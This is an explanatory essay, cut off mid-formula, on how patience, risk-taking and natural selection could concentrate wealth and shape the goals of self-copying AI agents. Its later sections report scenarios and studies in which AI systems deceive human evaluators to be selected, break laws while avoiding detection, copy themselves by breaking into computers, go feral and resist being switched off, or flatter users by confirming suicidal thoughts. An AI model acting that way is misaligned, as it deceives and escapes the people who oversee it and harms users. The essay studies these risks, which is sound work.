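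If robots can do all the work, extra robots stay useful even when there are no extra people to operate them. Accumulating capital then no longer raises wages enough to correct inequality, and capital's share of income tends towards 100%. In the United States, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate that it is above 0.9 for shares in public companies. They expect that income inequality would settle at a level such as 0.95 if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation. The highest national Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

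Differences in saving would concentrate capital ownership further. In the past, heirs have often squandered family fortunes, and talented people who started with little have built new ones. Trammell and Patel expect both processes to weaken. Trusts, and AI agents that reliably follow instructions, could stop heirs from spending, and the successful entrepreneurs would be AI systems, which are capital that somebody already owns. A family that spent its fortune could not earn it back by working. Nearly everything would eventually belong to heirs of people who were rich when automation arrived, specifically those whose families saved most and invested for long-run growth.

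How fast wealth concentrates depends on how owners decide what to spend. Suppose the return is 30% a year. If one owner spends a fifth of its income and another spends nothing, the spender's wealth grows six points a year more slowly and halves relative to the other's every 12 years. If the spender instead spends 1% of its wealth each year, as an owner with logarithmic utility and a 1% discount rate would, halving takes 69 years at any return. Faster growth therefore speeds up concentration only if owners' spending rises with their returns.

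While the return stays this high, owners who lose share still grow richer, unlike those in Becker's model. That changes when natural resources become scarce. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5% and presume it will rise to 100% as solar panels and robot factories fill the world. The economy would then resemble the one in the table above, in which the landowner's decision to keep or sell matters most.

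### Human-made goods and the desire to expand

In June 2026 Patel discussed these questions with Trammell and Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. Imas argued that people will keep paying for goods and services that involve a human. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if an AI had. When the print was one of 500, the human-made version lost much of its value, while the price of the AI version did not change. As machines make everything else cheap, a growing share of spending could go to goods and services that involve a human.

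Patel replied that selection also acts on preferences, so the agents that accumulate most will probably be those that always want more computing power or factories, rather than those that want human company. He mentioned Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn his Meta shares into dividends and spend them but mostly leaves the money invested.

Trammell distinguishes a taste for human-made goods, which does not by itself lower an owner's share of wealth, from an easily satisfied appetite, which does. One person may want a human therapist while another is content with an AI. If both lose interest in additional machine-made goods equally quickly, they have about the same reason to save, so neither's wealth outgrows the other's. If the second person never tires of machine-made goods, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, that person saves more and ends up with most of the wealth. Almost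 all spending then goes to capital.

High growth can also lead equally patient agents to save very different amounts if they have different goals, because it changes the relative prices of the things they want. Trammell described an economy in which one robot can turn into a hundred within a year while the number of ballerinas stays the same. If robots become a hundred times cheaper relative to ballet tickets, an investor who waits a year has a hundred times as many robots but can afford no more ballet. The return on saving is then zero for someone who wants ballet and enormous for someone who wants robots or star systems.

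Imas doubted that many people want wealth for its own sake. He said that most rich people also want admiration, and that in the past they have bought things and built libraries. He accepted that a few exceptions could decide the outcome if wealth is concentrated enough, and said he had no answer to that. Trammell thought that people who want wealth for its own sake already exist but have not taken over, because they die, their children squander the money or their foundations spend it.

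Trammell also gave the example of a utilitarian whose moral goal is to create as many happy beings as possible. This goal always leaves a use for more wealth, so the utilitarian has reason to go on saving for a very long time. Patel's example was a self-copying space probe that uses each solar system it reaches to get to more solar systems. Both may save as much as each other for centuries, but only the utilitarian plans to stop expanding eventually and spend what it has saved.

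### Objections to the forecast

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but thinks several of them are hidden and implausible. The conclusion requires that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they make sensible decisions in a world of minds far more capable than their own, and that others respect their property at any scale, up to galaxies. Mowshowitz asks why Trammell and Patel treat charitable trusts, but not AIs, as a growing class of owner. If AIs may own property, he argues, the best returns will go to AIs whose goal is to accumulate it.

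In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit likewise predicted that the human share of capital would fall to roughly zero. He argued that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that AIs will know better than people which kinds are valuable, and that human investors cannot just buy a little of everything.

These objections concern who the patient owners will be, but they don't change how patience concentrates capital. In Ramsey's argument, an owner is defined only by a discount rate and a stock of capital, so the argument applies equally to a family trust, a foundation or an AI agent. If AI agents can own property and spend less of it than people do, the argument implies that they will end up owning everything, just as the most patient family would.

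Economists in the debate that Mowshowitz reviews also argued that capital's share cannot reach 100%, because wear and tear keeps the capital stock finite. That is true in the table above, where land limits production. But if output grows in proportion to capital, as in Trammell and Patel's main scenario, the stock can grow without limit as long as machines produce more than is needed to replace them.

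Mowshowitz also questions whether a small share is a problem. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. A reader replied with the mock byline "Man About To Be Killed By His Galactic Neighbors". Who is right depends on whether the law protects small owners or they have to rely on their own strength. Trammell and Patel want to prevent such a concentration of wealth with a steep, internationally coordinated tax on capital.

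### Does patience favour altruists?

Selection for patience would be good news if patient agents had good goals, as Paul Christiano argued in 2013 in *Why might the future be good?* He objected to the common view that competition must eventually eliminate altruism. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as one that wants to fill it with copies of itself, and it can expand first and help people later. This argument is an early form of the strategy-stealing assumption.

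Christiano gave two reasons why evolution has not worked this way so far. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so they evolved direct urges to eat and reproduce. Parents and founders also cannot pass on their values reliably, since children and new employees arrive with values of their own. Neither obstacle would apply to machines that could plan far ahead and copy their values exactly.

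Selection would then favour whoever cares most about the distant future. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about the politics of the next century work on institutions instead of short-term victories. People with purely selfish wishes mostly care about the near future, so they would lose influence. Christiano believed that people's long-term wishes today are largely altruistic. He guessed that, by his own standards, a mixture of them would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

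The argument depends on people passing today's values to machines before those values drift. A commenter asked why we should expect that, and suggested that agents with stable values might be too inefficient to compete. Christiano put humanity's chance of handling the transition above 50% but below 90%.

It is also puzzling that billions of years of competition have not produced patient owners of capital. In his blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Robin Hanson observed that financial returns have long been well above growth rates. With logarithmic utility, this gap equals the discount rate of the people who own the capital, so a large gap means that they are impatient.

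One of Hanson's explanations is genetic: a child carries half of a parent's genes, so evolution would lead parents to value resources for their children about half as much as resources for themselves. Over a 30-year generation, this is a discount rate of 2.3% a year. He leaned towards another explanation, that human cultures have not yet found trustworthy ways to hold assets and carry out plans over long periods. A commenter thought ageing was a simpler reason to spend early. Digital minds could escape all three limits, because an exact copy shares all of the original's goals, need not age and can carry out the original's plan.

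Patience helps agents gain resources whether their long-term goals are good or bad. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) turns Christiano's argument into a population model based on the replicator equation. If the population contains only short-sighted people and altruists with long-term aims, and the altruists always spread faster, the altruists' share tends to 100%. Crawford then adds *fanatics*, who also care about the distant future but want something terrible, such as the supremacy of one ethnic group.

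In Crawford's example, altruists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, while everyone else spreads at 1. Because most people are short-sighted, altruists at first gain ground, reaching just over 20% after about eight time steps. By then the fanatics have become numerous, and the altruists' share, calculated from the equations, falls back to near 1% by step 20.

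Crawford chose these rates for illustration and does not claim that fanatics will always spread faster. He argues that nobody has good reason to expect altruists to spread faster than every rival. Fanatical movements have recruited quickly in times of fear and crisis, and are more willing to seize power by force. Altruists may win more allies through compromise, but may also hesitate to take drastic action because they worry about its distant consequences.

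Crawford doubts that long-term thinkers will necessarily prevail even over the short-sighted, because a leader who cares only about the next few years can still change institutions for centuries. This is a stronger objection to Christiano's claims about politics than to his claim about investment, since an investor who spends early does end up with less wealth than one who waits. But patient investing gives altruists no advantage over equally patient rivals. If an altruist and a fanatic both have discount rates of zero and earn the same return, their shares never change, and the future depends on how much each owned at the start.

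Some altruistic goals also involve spending soon. Someone who wants to relieve suffering today behaves like an impatient owner and loses share to someone who wants to relieve it in a thousand years. Selection for patience may therefore favour altruism towards the distant future over altruism towards anyone alive now.

### Risk and ruin

A perfectly patient owner can still lose everything by betting too much. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any fraction of its wealth, at even odds, on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. Each unit bet on heads earns 0.2 on average, so betting everything on every toss gives the highest average wealth, but a single tail leaves the agent with nothing. Its chance of lasting ten tosses is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

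An agent that bets a fraction f multiplies its wealth by 1 + f when it wins and by 1 − f when it loses. Over many tosses, about 60% are wins, so the long-run growth rate per toss is

g = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The growth rate g is highest, at about 2.0%, when f = 20%. This policy, the *Kelly rule*, maximises the average logarithm of wealth rather than average wealth.

| Fraction bet | Average wealth after 100 tosses (start = 1) | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
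|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 51 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 2,200 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 13,800 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 83 million | 0 |

The large averages come from extremely unlikely runs of luck. An agent that bets 40% each time typically loses money, even though the coin is in its favour. Trammell and Patel state that if everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, the people who invest approximately by the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up with almost everything in the long run.

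An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips would stake everything on every favourable bet. Selection would probably eliminate it, along with any power-maximiser that treats risk the same way, leaving only cautious power-maximisers.

### Copies that bet alike

Copying a mind many times does not necessarily spread its risks. Suppose 100 copies bet at even money on coins that land heads 60% of the time, and they pool their wealth and divide it equally after each toss. If each copy bets its whole share on a separate coin, about 60 of them win, and the pool grows by nearly 20% per toss. If they all bet everything on the same coin, they lose everything at the first tail. To maximize long-run growth in that case, each copy should bet 20% of its share, as a single agent would.

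Exact copies with the same information will tend to bet on the same coin, because they agree on which is best. They can spread their bets, but this does not protect them from a shared mistake. If they all believe that every coin has a 60% chance of heads when the real chance is 45%, the pool shrinks by about 10% per toss even when they bet on 100 coins. A million copies of a digital mind may therefore face the investment risks of a population with only a few members.

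### Accurate beliefs against patience

Patience and accurate beliefs can compensate for each other. Blume and Easley, whose work on market selection the first section introduced, and Alvaro Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied traders who choose both how much to save and what to bet on. They assumed bounded total resources and *complete markets*, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Sandroni found that among equally patient traders, those with accurate forecasts drive out the others. When patience differs too, we can compare traders by adding two numbers:

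survival index = discount rate + error in beliefs

The trader with the lowest index survives, and those with higher ones vanish. The error is the average logarithm of the true probability of what happens divided by the probability that the trader gave it. For the 60% coin, a trader who believes the chance is 50% has an error of

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

If the market offers one such bet a year, this mistake has the same effect as two extra percentage points of impatience. Its size equals the growth rate of the Kelly bettor above, because a trader who thinks the coin is fair gives up that growth. A trader who puts the chance at 55% has an error of only 0.005. With a discount rate of 2%, this trader has an index of 2.5% and drives out a perfectly accurate trader who discounts at 3%.

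Attitudes to risk do not appear in this index. A cautious trader who faces the same prices as a bolder one can make up for smaller bets by saving more. The theorems assume that traders will do almost anything to avoid ending up with nothing, so they do not cover an agent that bets everything. They also depend on complete markets, in which people can trade every risk. Blume and Easley showed that when markets are incomplete, a trader with mistaken beliefs can survive and even displace an accurate one, for instance because excessive optimism leads it to save more.

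Hongjun Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, extended the analysis to growing economies. The index then has a third term, the economy's growth rate times the speed at which a trader's satisfaction levels off as the trader gets richer. This speed is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for a trader whose satisfaction levels off faster. Such a trader expects to be rich later, when extra spending will add little to its satisfaction, so it prefers to spend now.

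Suppose trader A has a discount rate of 3% and logarithmic utility, while trader B has a discount rate of 1% and a speed of 3. Both have accurate beliefs. Without growth, B wins because it is more patient. If the economy grows at 2% a year, A's index is 3% + 2% = 5% and B's is 1% + 6% = 7%, so A wins with the lower index. At 30% growth, A's index is 58 percentage points lower than B's. This illustrates Trammell's point that in a fast-growing economy, being hard to satisfy can matter far more than being patient.

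Yan also found that selection can be very slow, and the size of typical errors explains why. Suppose two equally patient investors with logarithmic utility invest in a stock market whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. If one estimates the average return correctly and the other overestimates it by one point, the second investor's wealth relative to the first's typically shrinks by (0.01/0.2)²/2, or 0.125%, a year and takes about 555 years to halve. If the overestimate is five points, halving takes about 22 years.

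Trammell and Patel expect differences in investing skill to disappear, because everyone with the same budget can buy the same AI advice. Saving and risk-taking would then mostly determine who owns the capital. Advice of equal quality could also lead most investors to make the same bets, as copies of the same agent do.

### When larger owners earn more

All these results assume that large and small fortunes can earn the same return, which Trammell and Patel doubt. Some investments have fixed costs, such as researching a company before buying part of it, and a large investor can spread them over more money. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Private companies, which most people cannot invest in, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

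If returns rise with wealth, a rich owner can stay ahead of a more patient one. Suppose a rich owner spends 2% of its wealth each year, a poorer, more patient owner spends 1%, and the annual return rises by one percentage point for every tenfold increase in wealth. If the rich owner starts with exactly ten times as much, its extra return just covers its extra spending, and the ratio stays at ten. If it starts with 20 times as much, it has 40 times as much after about 160 years. If it starts with only five times as much, the patient owner catches up after about 276 years.

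The same two owners can reach opposite outcomes depending on where they start. The starting point also affects how much risk a small owner should take. With equal returns, the Kelly rule is the best guide to long-run growth, but an owner below the threshold falls behind even if it follows the rule. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a significant share of the future to take unusually large risks while they are poor, even though they will probably go bust, and to save carefully if they succeed.

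The forum essay *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* describes an extreme case of increasing returns. Human companies become slow and careless as they grow, but an AI agent can copy itself whenever a new business needs more attention. The fastest-growing company could therefore keep buying its way into other industries until it owned everything of value. Since all the agents are clever and think alike, the winner would be whoever had more capital, earlier access to powerful AI or better luck early on. The essay offers no model or data, and it assumes that copying removes every disadvantage of size, including the difficulty of coordinating the copies.

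Small owners can escape the disadvantage by pooling their money in a fund, which pays the fixed costs once and can invest wherever a large owner can. In the June 2026 discussion, Trammell noted that private companies still make up well under 20% of the market value of all but the smallest American companies. He expected it to become easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy. If he is right, patience and risk-taking will again decide who gains share, but the initial distribution of capital will matter more than either if the best investments stay closed to outsiders.

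## Arguments that natural selection will shape AI goals

Models of saving predict who ends up with the capital, given each owner's goals. When agents copy themselves, a goal can also spread or disappear along with the lineage that holds it. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect natural selection to leave mostly agents that spend little on anything except growth. Others reply that people decide which AI systems to copy, and will choose systems that serve them.

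### Bostrom's scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against the "Panglossian view" that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He considered that record weak evidence because observers, who exist only on planets where evolution went well, would see a history of progress even if life had failed almost everywhere else. Even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable, later evolution could still eliminate what people value about it.

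In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads learn to separate minds into modules and trade them. An upload can rent one module to do its arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words and another to manage its life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and lose out to those that rent. Eventually the economy may consist of modules and vast networks of modules, with no conscious mind among them. Bostrom worried that nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth, though he did not object to machines replacing biological humans. Minds of roughly human scope might survive if modules work well only with other modules that suit them, but he saw no strong reason to expect this.

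In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship for their own sake because these tastes helped their ancestors leave descendants. Bostrom saw no guarantee that these tastes would keep helping. The fittest future minds might spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks that raise output by a tiny fraction. He called agents *eudaemonic* if they keep both consciousness and such enjoyments. These enjoyments are non-reproducing goals if they bring in no resources.

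People have so much leisure today partly because human desires have not adapted to modern conditions. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and few men do. Slow human reproduction also makes this leisure possible, but digital minds that copy themselves would not have that limit. Bostrom calculated that even settling space at the speed of light would increase resources only with the square of time, so exponential copying would soon outpace it. A government that guaranteed every copy an income would quickly go bankrupt.

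Leisure might nevertheless survive as a way of signalling ability. People danced and told jokes long before modern prosperity, and one explanation is that these activities display qualities that are hard to fake. A peacock must be healthy to carry a huge tail, and someone who writes good poetry probably has a good mind. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that this would protect enjoyable activities. First, much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. Second, advanced minds could let auditors inspect them directly, much as lenders look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. Third, a signal can be hard to fake without being worth anything in itself. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people in north-western America, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

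### Why Bostrom wanted global coordination

If eudaemonic agents are less fit than their rivals, they may lose everything, or they may keep what they have while their share of all resources falls. Bostrom doubted that they could defend their property indefinitely. But he thought the second outcome would also be a disaster, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. This judgement assumes that the share eudaemonic agents hold matters, and not just the amount.

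Banning the creation of rivals would not be enough to prevent natural selection, because some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and give up leisure to make more. Unless these people disappeared from the population, their copies would come to dominate it.

The alternative is to change which agents are fittest, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Bostrom gave three reasons why voluntary funding from people who value such minds may not be enough: stronger agents may steal from these people, their values may drift over time, and each may leave the cost to others. If a million people want eudaemonic minds to exist in the far future, each can reason that one contribution makes no difference.

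A single country could not solve the problem for long. A country that supported leisure would grow more slowly than those that did not, so selection would resume between countries. A government that foresaw this might cut its support well before any rival overtook it. Bostrom concluded that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution in the long run. This could be a world government, a stable alliance or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code.

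He also considered whether eudaemonic agents might survive a war for resources. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for a secure place in the alliance that went on to win. But the victorious alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and the world would have suffered a war to reach it.

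Bostrom argued that if unguided evolution would eliminate eudaemonic agents, then only global coordination can preserve them. He did not claim that either scenario is likely. He added that a singleton could bring its own dangers, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

### What selection requires

According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires three conditions: individuals vary, they resemble the individuals they came from, and different variants multiply at different rates. None of these requires genes or living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI agents will meet all three.

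Exact copying removes one source of variation. Bostrom pointed out that an upload could check a copy against the original before running it, and that encryption could make almost any random change fatal. But minds also change when they learn, acquire new abilities or combine modules, and they may differ from the start. Hendrycks expects companies, armies and individuals to adapt AI agents to their own purposes, which would produce many more variants.

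Copied software easily meets the second condition. Hendrycks notes that even a system trained from scratch resembles its predecessors if developers reuse their data, designs and training environments. This resemblance does not guarantee that successors inherit a particular goal. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) includes a request that AI readers not make themselves evolve. One stated reason is that traits drift away unless selection maintains them, so a reader's distant descendants would no longer be the same entity.

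The third condition holds whenever cheaper or more capable agents get more hardware. It would fail if a law fixed the number of copies of each mind.

The *Price equation* shows how inheritance and unequal growth combine. Let z be any trait, f the factor by which an individual multiplies, and f̄ the population average of f. From one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (offspring's z − parent's z)

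where the last average gives each parent a weight proportional to its number of offspring. The covariance is positive if individuals with a high z multiply faster than the rest. The last term measures how the trait changes as it passes to offspring.

Let z be 1 for the spender in the first section, who spent a fifth of a 5% return, and 0 for the grower. The average of z is the spender's share. If the two start with equal holdings that grow by 4% and 5% a year, the covariance is 0.5 × (1.04/1.045 − 1), or about −0.0024, so the spender's share falls by 0.24 percentage points in the first year. With exact copying, the last term is zero and nothing offsets this loss. The drift towards the spender's goal described in the first section would make the last term positive.

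Near-perfect copying preserves a lineage's goal even if that goal slows its growth, but it does not stop another lineage from growing faster. Perfect copying would also keep such goals from reappearing by mutation, because agents that put their resources into growth would never produce descendants that use them for other things.

A lineage that copies itself slowly can outgrow a faster one if its copies are more accurate. A design that triples each generation but loses 60% of its copies grows by a factor of only 1.2, while one that doubles and loses 10% grows by a factor of 1.8. Experiments with viruses have confirmed a similar effect.

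### Competition and selfish AI

Hendrycks's argument rests on two premises, that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

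In Hendrycks's scenario, companies give AI agents more decisions because the agents work faster and cost less than people. After months without errors, managers stop checking the agents' work. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them only to avoid getting caught. The second instruction leaves an agent more options, so companies that use it tend to do better and others copy them. AI agents then take over the design of their successors, and a new generation takes minutes instead of years. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful rivals will outcompete it. Hendrycks acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition.

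This is Bostrom's argument with constraints in place of leisure. An agent that obeys the law when it could profit from breaking it gives up gains that a less scrupulous rival would take. But Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly, even though the employer wanted the AI to take the job. By this definition, almost anything that spreads is selfish, and whether it harms people depends on what made it spread.

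### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think Hendrycks shows only that AI systems meet Lewontin's minimal conditions for selection, then draws a conclusion that holds only when selection is *blind*, meaning that no intelligent agent does the selecting. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs have more offspring than others. But breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding, so most breeds have become gentle.

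Their test of domestication is who controls reproduction. A cat that chooses its own mates is at most partly domesticated. AI systems are fully domesticated by this standard, because people decide which ones to develop and release. But domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to be as lethal as possible while keeping complete control of their reproduction.

Hendrycks worried that competition would take the choice away from people. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because passengers, regulators and courts punished accidents. They accept that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well. But they compare these engineers to breeders before modern genetics, who produced tame animals without knowing how inheritance worked.

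A clever AI agent might behave well only to be selected. The two philosophers reply that only an already selfish agent would do this, so such deception does not explain how selfishness would evolve. Natural selection would be responsible for the selfishness only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the designers failed to notice the change and select against it.

They agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computing time or money without human supervision. After many generations, such systems could strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

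*Evolvable AI* (2026), by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, challenges the comparison with domestication. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. It argues that animal breeders mostly select for traits such as milk yield, which do not affect control, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, the trait that lets people control animals. It also points out that many users and hobbyists now copy and modify freely available models, so no single breeder is in charge.

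In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answered that most crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders. Since these breeders wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog rather than one dangerous kind. Greater intelligence has not made chess programs harder to control, even though they far surpass every human player, but this is weak evidence about AI agents because a chess program can only choose moves. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They add that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

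Boudry thinks feral AI systems will probably appear at some point, by accident or through malice, and that attempts to remove them would favour the ones best at hiding, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race rather than a final victory for the feral systems, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. In *What Does AI Want?*, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

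Domestication can also harm users. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI is selected for submissiveness, but describes chatbots that please users by confirming their paranoid or suicidal thoughts. Selection by people favors the behavior they reward, which may not be good for them.

### Harris's theory of self-designing AI

The dispute so far rests on analogies with animals and products. Kenneth Harris of University College London treats the question mathematically in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). Existing evolutionary theory assumes that offspring differ from their parents by small random mutations that later mutations can reverse. Harris replaces these mutations with a tree of programs that branches in one direction, from each program to the successors it might design. Each program determines how likely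 each of its possible successors is, while people determine the program's fitness f, the amount of computing power they give its descendants.

In biology, if offspring inherit fitness exactly, average fitness cannot fall. When the trait z in the Price equation is fitness, the average then rises by the variance of fitness divided by its average. But a program that designs its own successor may produce something very different from itself, so the last term of the equation can be large and negative. If every program designs a single successor less fit than itself, average fitness falls each generation and may approach zero.

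In the long run, a program's share of resources depends on its *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its descendants' combined computing power grows per generation. If Z(s) is that combined computing power after s generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows, when that limit exists.

Suppose a first program splits one unit of computing power equally between two successors, A and B. A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After two generations, A's lineage holds 1 unit and B's holds 0.5. Two generations later, B's lineage is ahead, with 1.125 units to 1, and by the tenth generation it holds about 93% of the total. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 1.5. Average fitness falls from 1.5 to 1.17 when A's less fit descendants appear, then rises back towards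 1.5.

B might be a program that devotes its first generation to research, which leaves it with fewer immediate offspring but more descendants later. Pursuing a non-reproducing goal uses resources without ever increasing the number of descendants, so it lowers both immediate fitness and the lineage exponent.

Harris proves that fitness approaches the least upper bound of reachable programs' fitness, assuming that this bound is finite and that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself (*η-locking*). A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces further locked copies.

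The proof starts from any fitness level slightly below the maximum. Some line of locked copies has fitness above that level and so multiplies faster than it. Every program outside such lines either has low fitness or loses at least a fraction η of its descendants to them each generation, so the rest of the population multiplies more slowly. The high-fitness locked copies therefore take over.

Suppose the first design in a chain has fitness 1, the second has fitness 2, and fitness then halves with each new design (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on). Without locked copies, the population declines as fitness falls. The table shows what happens if a tenth of every program's descendants are locked copies.

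| Generation | Fitness without locking | Average fitness with locking | Share held by locked copies of the fittest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.90 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.09 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 1.67 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1.99 | 99.4% |

Now suppose the first design has a fitness of 1 because it spends half its resources on music. Its locked copies keep the goal perfectly and always hold 0.1 units of computing power. Their share falls from 10% in the first generation to 0.2% in the tenth.

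If every program starts with a goal that lowers its fitness, and no program ever designs a successor without that goal, then designs that lack it are not *reachable*, and the goal survives however fit those designs might have been. Bostrom thought such a ban on rivals impractical, because it fails as soon as one lineage drops the goal and keeps its other abilities.

The conclusions are much weaker without the two assumptions. If programs are only somewhat likely to produce a successor at least as fit as themselves, average fitness can fluctuate forever. If fitness has no upper bound, very unfit programs can keep reappearing in large numbers even with locking.

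### Deception and other rewarded traits

Harris applies the theorem to AI systems that people judge partly by appearances. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of up to 5 points from real capability and up to 2 from deceiving human evaluators, and that its skill at one does not affect how its successors inherit the other. The highest possible fitness is then 7, and a population can approach it only if both contributions approach their maximums. An honest program with perfect capability scores 5 and loses to an equally capable deceptive one.

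This is one answer to Boudry and Friederich's question of how deception could build up under human selection. No program has to be selfish at the start, as long as evaluators reward the results of deception without recognising it. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents that revised their own strategies under competition drifted towards deceiving others even where honest strategies could succeed.

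Harris suggests allocating computing power according to objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still learn to exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from fooling people. Even if average fitness were high, a single badly behaved program might cause a catastrophe.

The same reasoning applies to goals that use up resources. Suppose that devoting more resources to a goal lowers a program's fitness, and that successors inherit the amount devoted independently of capability. Under Harris's assumptions, the population then approaches the highest reachable capability and the lowest reachable use of resources on the goal. If people reward this use by enough to outweigh the loss of fitness, the population instead approaches the highest net reward.

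Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or change their designs in response to people or to one another. The model's tree structure also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of an older one. Boudry and Friederich consider such borrowing common in AI development and think it weakens natural selection because it mixes lines of descent. Borrowing could help preserve or displace a goal that puts a lineage at a competitive disadvantage. The lineage could adopt a rival's best methods and catch up, or it could adopt the rival's goals along with them.

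### Who sets the fitness function

When people decide which AI systems to copy, an AI gains computing power by helping them. Its help is like the concert with a paying audience in the first section. Domestication can therefore preserve any goal that the choosers reward enough. But people have no commercial reason to reward something only the AI values, such as its own enjoyment, and they may fail to tell real help from a convincing imitation.

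The companies that choose which AI systems to build also compete with one another. A company that pays for its AI systems' leisure, or for a public benefit that customers do not buy, has less to invest in the next generation of systems. Bostrom's argument about countries applies to companies too. Competing companies can afford safety when customers and regulators insist on it, as they do in aviation, but regulation must cover every serious competitor.

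Boudry and Friederich expect that once AI systems direct their own evolution, they will plan it instead of submitting to blind selection. Planning helps an AI pass its goals to its successors intact, but it doesn't help those successors keep pace with a rival that plans equally well and devotes fewer resources to goals other than reproduction. Foresight has no term of its own in the Price equation and changes the outcome only through what agents do with it. They could agree to limit competition, as Bostrom proposed, or wait until competition has ended before devoting resources to their goals.

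If nobody chooses which AI systems spread, these authors all expect selection to favour those that copy themselves quickly and are hard to remove. A lineage whose goal uses resources without helping it copy itself or survive would then lose share to any otherwise equal lineage without that goal, unless it has a niche or a protected income that faster growers can't take. Boudry's remark that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts gives some reassurance to people who might have to live alongside feral AI systems, but it gives little reason to expect that a feral system that spends its computing time on music would keep its share.

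## A market model in which machines copy their own software

Boudry and Friederich expect buyers to keep choosing AI systems that serve them, even under ruthless competition. This requires buyers to be able to tell those systems apart from ones that favour their own spread. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model, and asked for one. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a model in which human consumption can fall to zero even though people own every resource and firms compete to sell what people want.

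### The economy and its machines

Production needs hardware H and electricity E. Consumers own the firms and the electricity. The supply of electricity is fixed at one unit. Output F(H, E) has constant returns to scale, and each unit of output can become either one unit of consumption goods or one unit of new hardware. All hardware wears out each period, and replacing it leaves F(H, 1) − H for people to consume.

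As an illustration, take

F(H, E) = 4HE / (H + E)

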